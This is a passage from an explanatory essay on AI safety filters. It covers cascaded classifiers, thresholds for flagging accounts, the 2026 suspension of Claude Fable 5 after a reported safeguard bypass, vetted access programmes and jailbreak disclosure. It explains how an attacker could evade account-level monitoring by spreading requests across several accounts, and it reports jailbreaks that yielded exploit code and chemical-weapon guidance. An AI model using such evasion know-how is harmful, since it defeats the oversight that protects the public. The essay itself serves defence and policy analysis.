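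A cascade of filters can remove false alarms without raising the evasion rate much. If a second filter examines the 10,003 flagged exchanges, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and clears 99% of the harmless ones, about 2.9 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. Together, the filters have a false-positive rate of 0.01% and an evasion rate of 71%, below the 90% assumed in the last row of the table. However, the second filter must clear 99% of the exchanges that the first wrongly flagged, which is harder than performing as well on ordinary traffic.

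OpenAI uses the second check to reduce the burden on users too. On GPT-5.6 Sol, classifiers that read activations can pause a response while another model checks whether it is harmful. If that model classifies it as harmless, the response resumes, so a false alarm at the first stage only delays the response briefly.

The provider can also wait for several flags on one account, as in the earlier example of silent flagging. Suppose that the million exchanges come from 100,000 accounts with ten exchanges each, and one attacker sent all ten harmful ones:

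| Flags needed for review | Harmless accounts reviewed | Chance of reviewing the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,562 | 98% |
| 2 | 427 | 88% |
| 3 | 11 | 67% |

Requiring three flags reduces the number of accounts to review to about a dozen and still catches the attacker two times in three. None of the filters above could do as well on single exchanges.

The calculation depends on the attacker staying in one account. If they used ten accounts and sent one harmful exchange and nine harmless ones from each, each account would have only about a 3% chance of collecting two flags. Providers therefore need ways to link accounts. OpenAI lets companies that build on its models attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole company. Since false alarms also cluster on users such as toxicologists, the provider would have to look at what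 flagged users were doing rather than just count their flags.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The four terms in the security value of a filter became the subject of a public dispute in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it for cyberdefence. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The public release of Fable 5 therefore relied heavily on its filters.

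Three days later, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The directive didn't order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but Anthropic turned off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The directive was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

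The directive followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and reported that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that it had never claimed its safeguards were perfect. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every company the same way. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process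 set out in law, with clear technical grounds.

Later tests supported Anthropic's point about alternatives, though Anthropic ran them itself. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own older model Opus 4.8 also found the vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models.

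The government's stated grounds were much less detailed. The directive cited national security authorities, and according to Anthropic the letter gave no specifics. Anthropic understood from officials that they were worried about the jailbreak. Most of the public technical details come from the company, which had an interest in the outcome.

Still, there is a reasonable case for the directive. Only a filter kept the public from many of the abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and outsiders had got past part of it within three days. Officials couldn't yet know whether the same approach would lead to something worse. If it did, the damage might be impossible to undo, while a suspension could end as soon as the facts were clear. On this view, the harmless output in the Amazon report matters less than the doubt the report cast on the filter.

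Anthropic compared the output of the bypass with what other models offered, while an official worried about the next bypass would compare it with what Mythos 5 could do. Both comparisons are legitimate, but neither shows how likely a worse bypass was. The thousands of hours of testing before the launch made one seem less likely, and the speed of Amazon's discovery made one seem more likely, although a weakness at the edge of what a filter blocks is only weak evidence about the core.

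On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

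Before the restoration, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also made several commitments, without saying whether the government had required them:

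- Government testers will get early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- Anthropic will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

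The new classifier also flags more harmless requests in everyday coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, closing it prevented almost no harm directly and made the model less useful to legitimate users. The benefit would have to come from blocking more serious variants, or from giving the government enough confidence to let the model return. The second benefit was considerable for users who would otherwise have had no access to Fable 5.

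Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners then began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first two. Such a scale could help a government decide when to intervene, but it measures jailbreaks already found, and officials may have been worried about one that nobody had found yet.

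### Who bears the burden

Cybersecurity filters affect security researchers most, because their work often includes finding vulnerabilities and proving that an attacker could exploit them. A filter that blocks this work slows defenders, while attackers may have bypassed it or moved to another model. In that case, the burden on legitimate users reduces security.

OpenAI reports that its safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but concedes that they inconvenience harmless users. On deliberately difficult test sets, the monitors caught 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity examples and 94.8% of high-risk biology examples, though the two sets may not be equally difficult.

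One remedy is to apply different rules to different users. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, for example, offers vetted defenders two levels of access. As OpenAI describes them, Daybreak Blue provides general models with safeguards suited to authorised defensive work, while Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically for cybersecurity. OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous requests. Vetting lets a provider be stricter with the public without stopping most professional defenders.

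Vetting also has drawbacks. Researchers have to prove who they are and what they are working on, which is easier for a large security firm than for a student or an independent researcher in a country the provider considers high-risk. A criminal could also steal a trusted account, so OpenAI requires individual members to use stronger account security to keep access to its most capable cybersecurity models.

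Monitoring burdens even people whom the filter never blocks. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks and trace misuse, and it admits that this policy hurts its relationship with customers. A provider can't review an exchange it has deleted, so it has to keep some data if flags are to lead to discoveries. Those discoveries are valuable even when no filter stopped the attack, because the attack can still provide examples for training the next filter.

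Covert monitoring is harder to defend than retention the provider announces. Users who don't know that a flag exists can't challenge it, and nobody outside the company can check how often it is wrong, which by the calculation above could be almost always. A provider can keep its thresholds, keys and verdicts secret while publishing the fact that it monitors, what it looks for, how long it keeps the data and how often its reviews clear a flagged user. It can also let people appeal before it closes their accounts. Attackers would learn very little from this that they couldn't already assume.

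### Reporting a jailbreak

The cost of finding a jailbreak protects a model only until someone shares the jailbreak. If one person spends $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak and passes it to 1,000 others, the average cost falls to about $14 per person. How quickly the provider learns of the jailbreak and repairs the filter then matters more than how much it cost to find.

Researchers who find a jailbreak often have nowhere good to report it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. They say that, among leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have any concrete route for such reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

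Where programmes exist, they usually require researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks without its consent, even after they have been fixed. It isn't clear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. Developers also grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, although they have a reason to play down failures of their own safeguards.

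There are good reasons for some secrecy. A public jailbreak is available to everyone until the developer fixes it, and the harmful answers it has produced stay dangerous afterwards. Google also objects to disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, arguing that such problems need long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's quick fix for the Amazon bypass partly supports them, although it also made the filter less accurate for harmless requests.

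Anthropic's newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 comes closer to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish the findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The channel doesn't pay, which may limit how much effort researchers put in. Anthropic has no equivalent for biological or chemical weapons, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that government pressure, rather than the size of the risk, explains the difference.

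They propose that every developer keep a reporting channel open all year, publish its grading criteria and limit NDAs to harmful outputs and full prompts. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and allow publication after a limited period for repairs. Software security has had such a body since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began handling vulnerability reports in the United States. A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would hold attacks that still work, so it would need very strong security. It could also publish how long each company takes to repair a reported jailbreak, which outsiders currently cannot compare.
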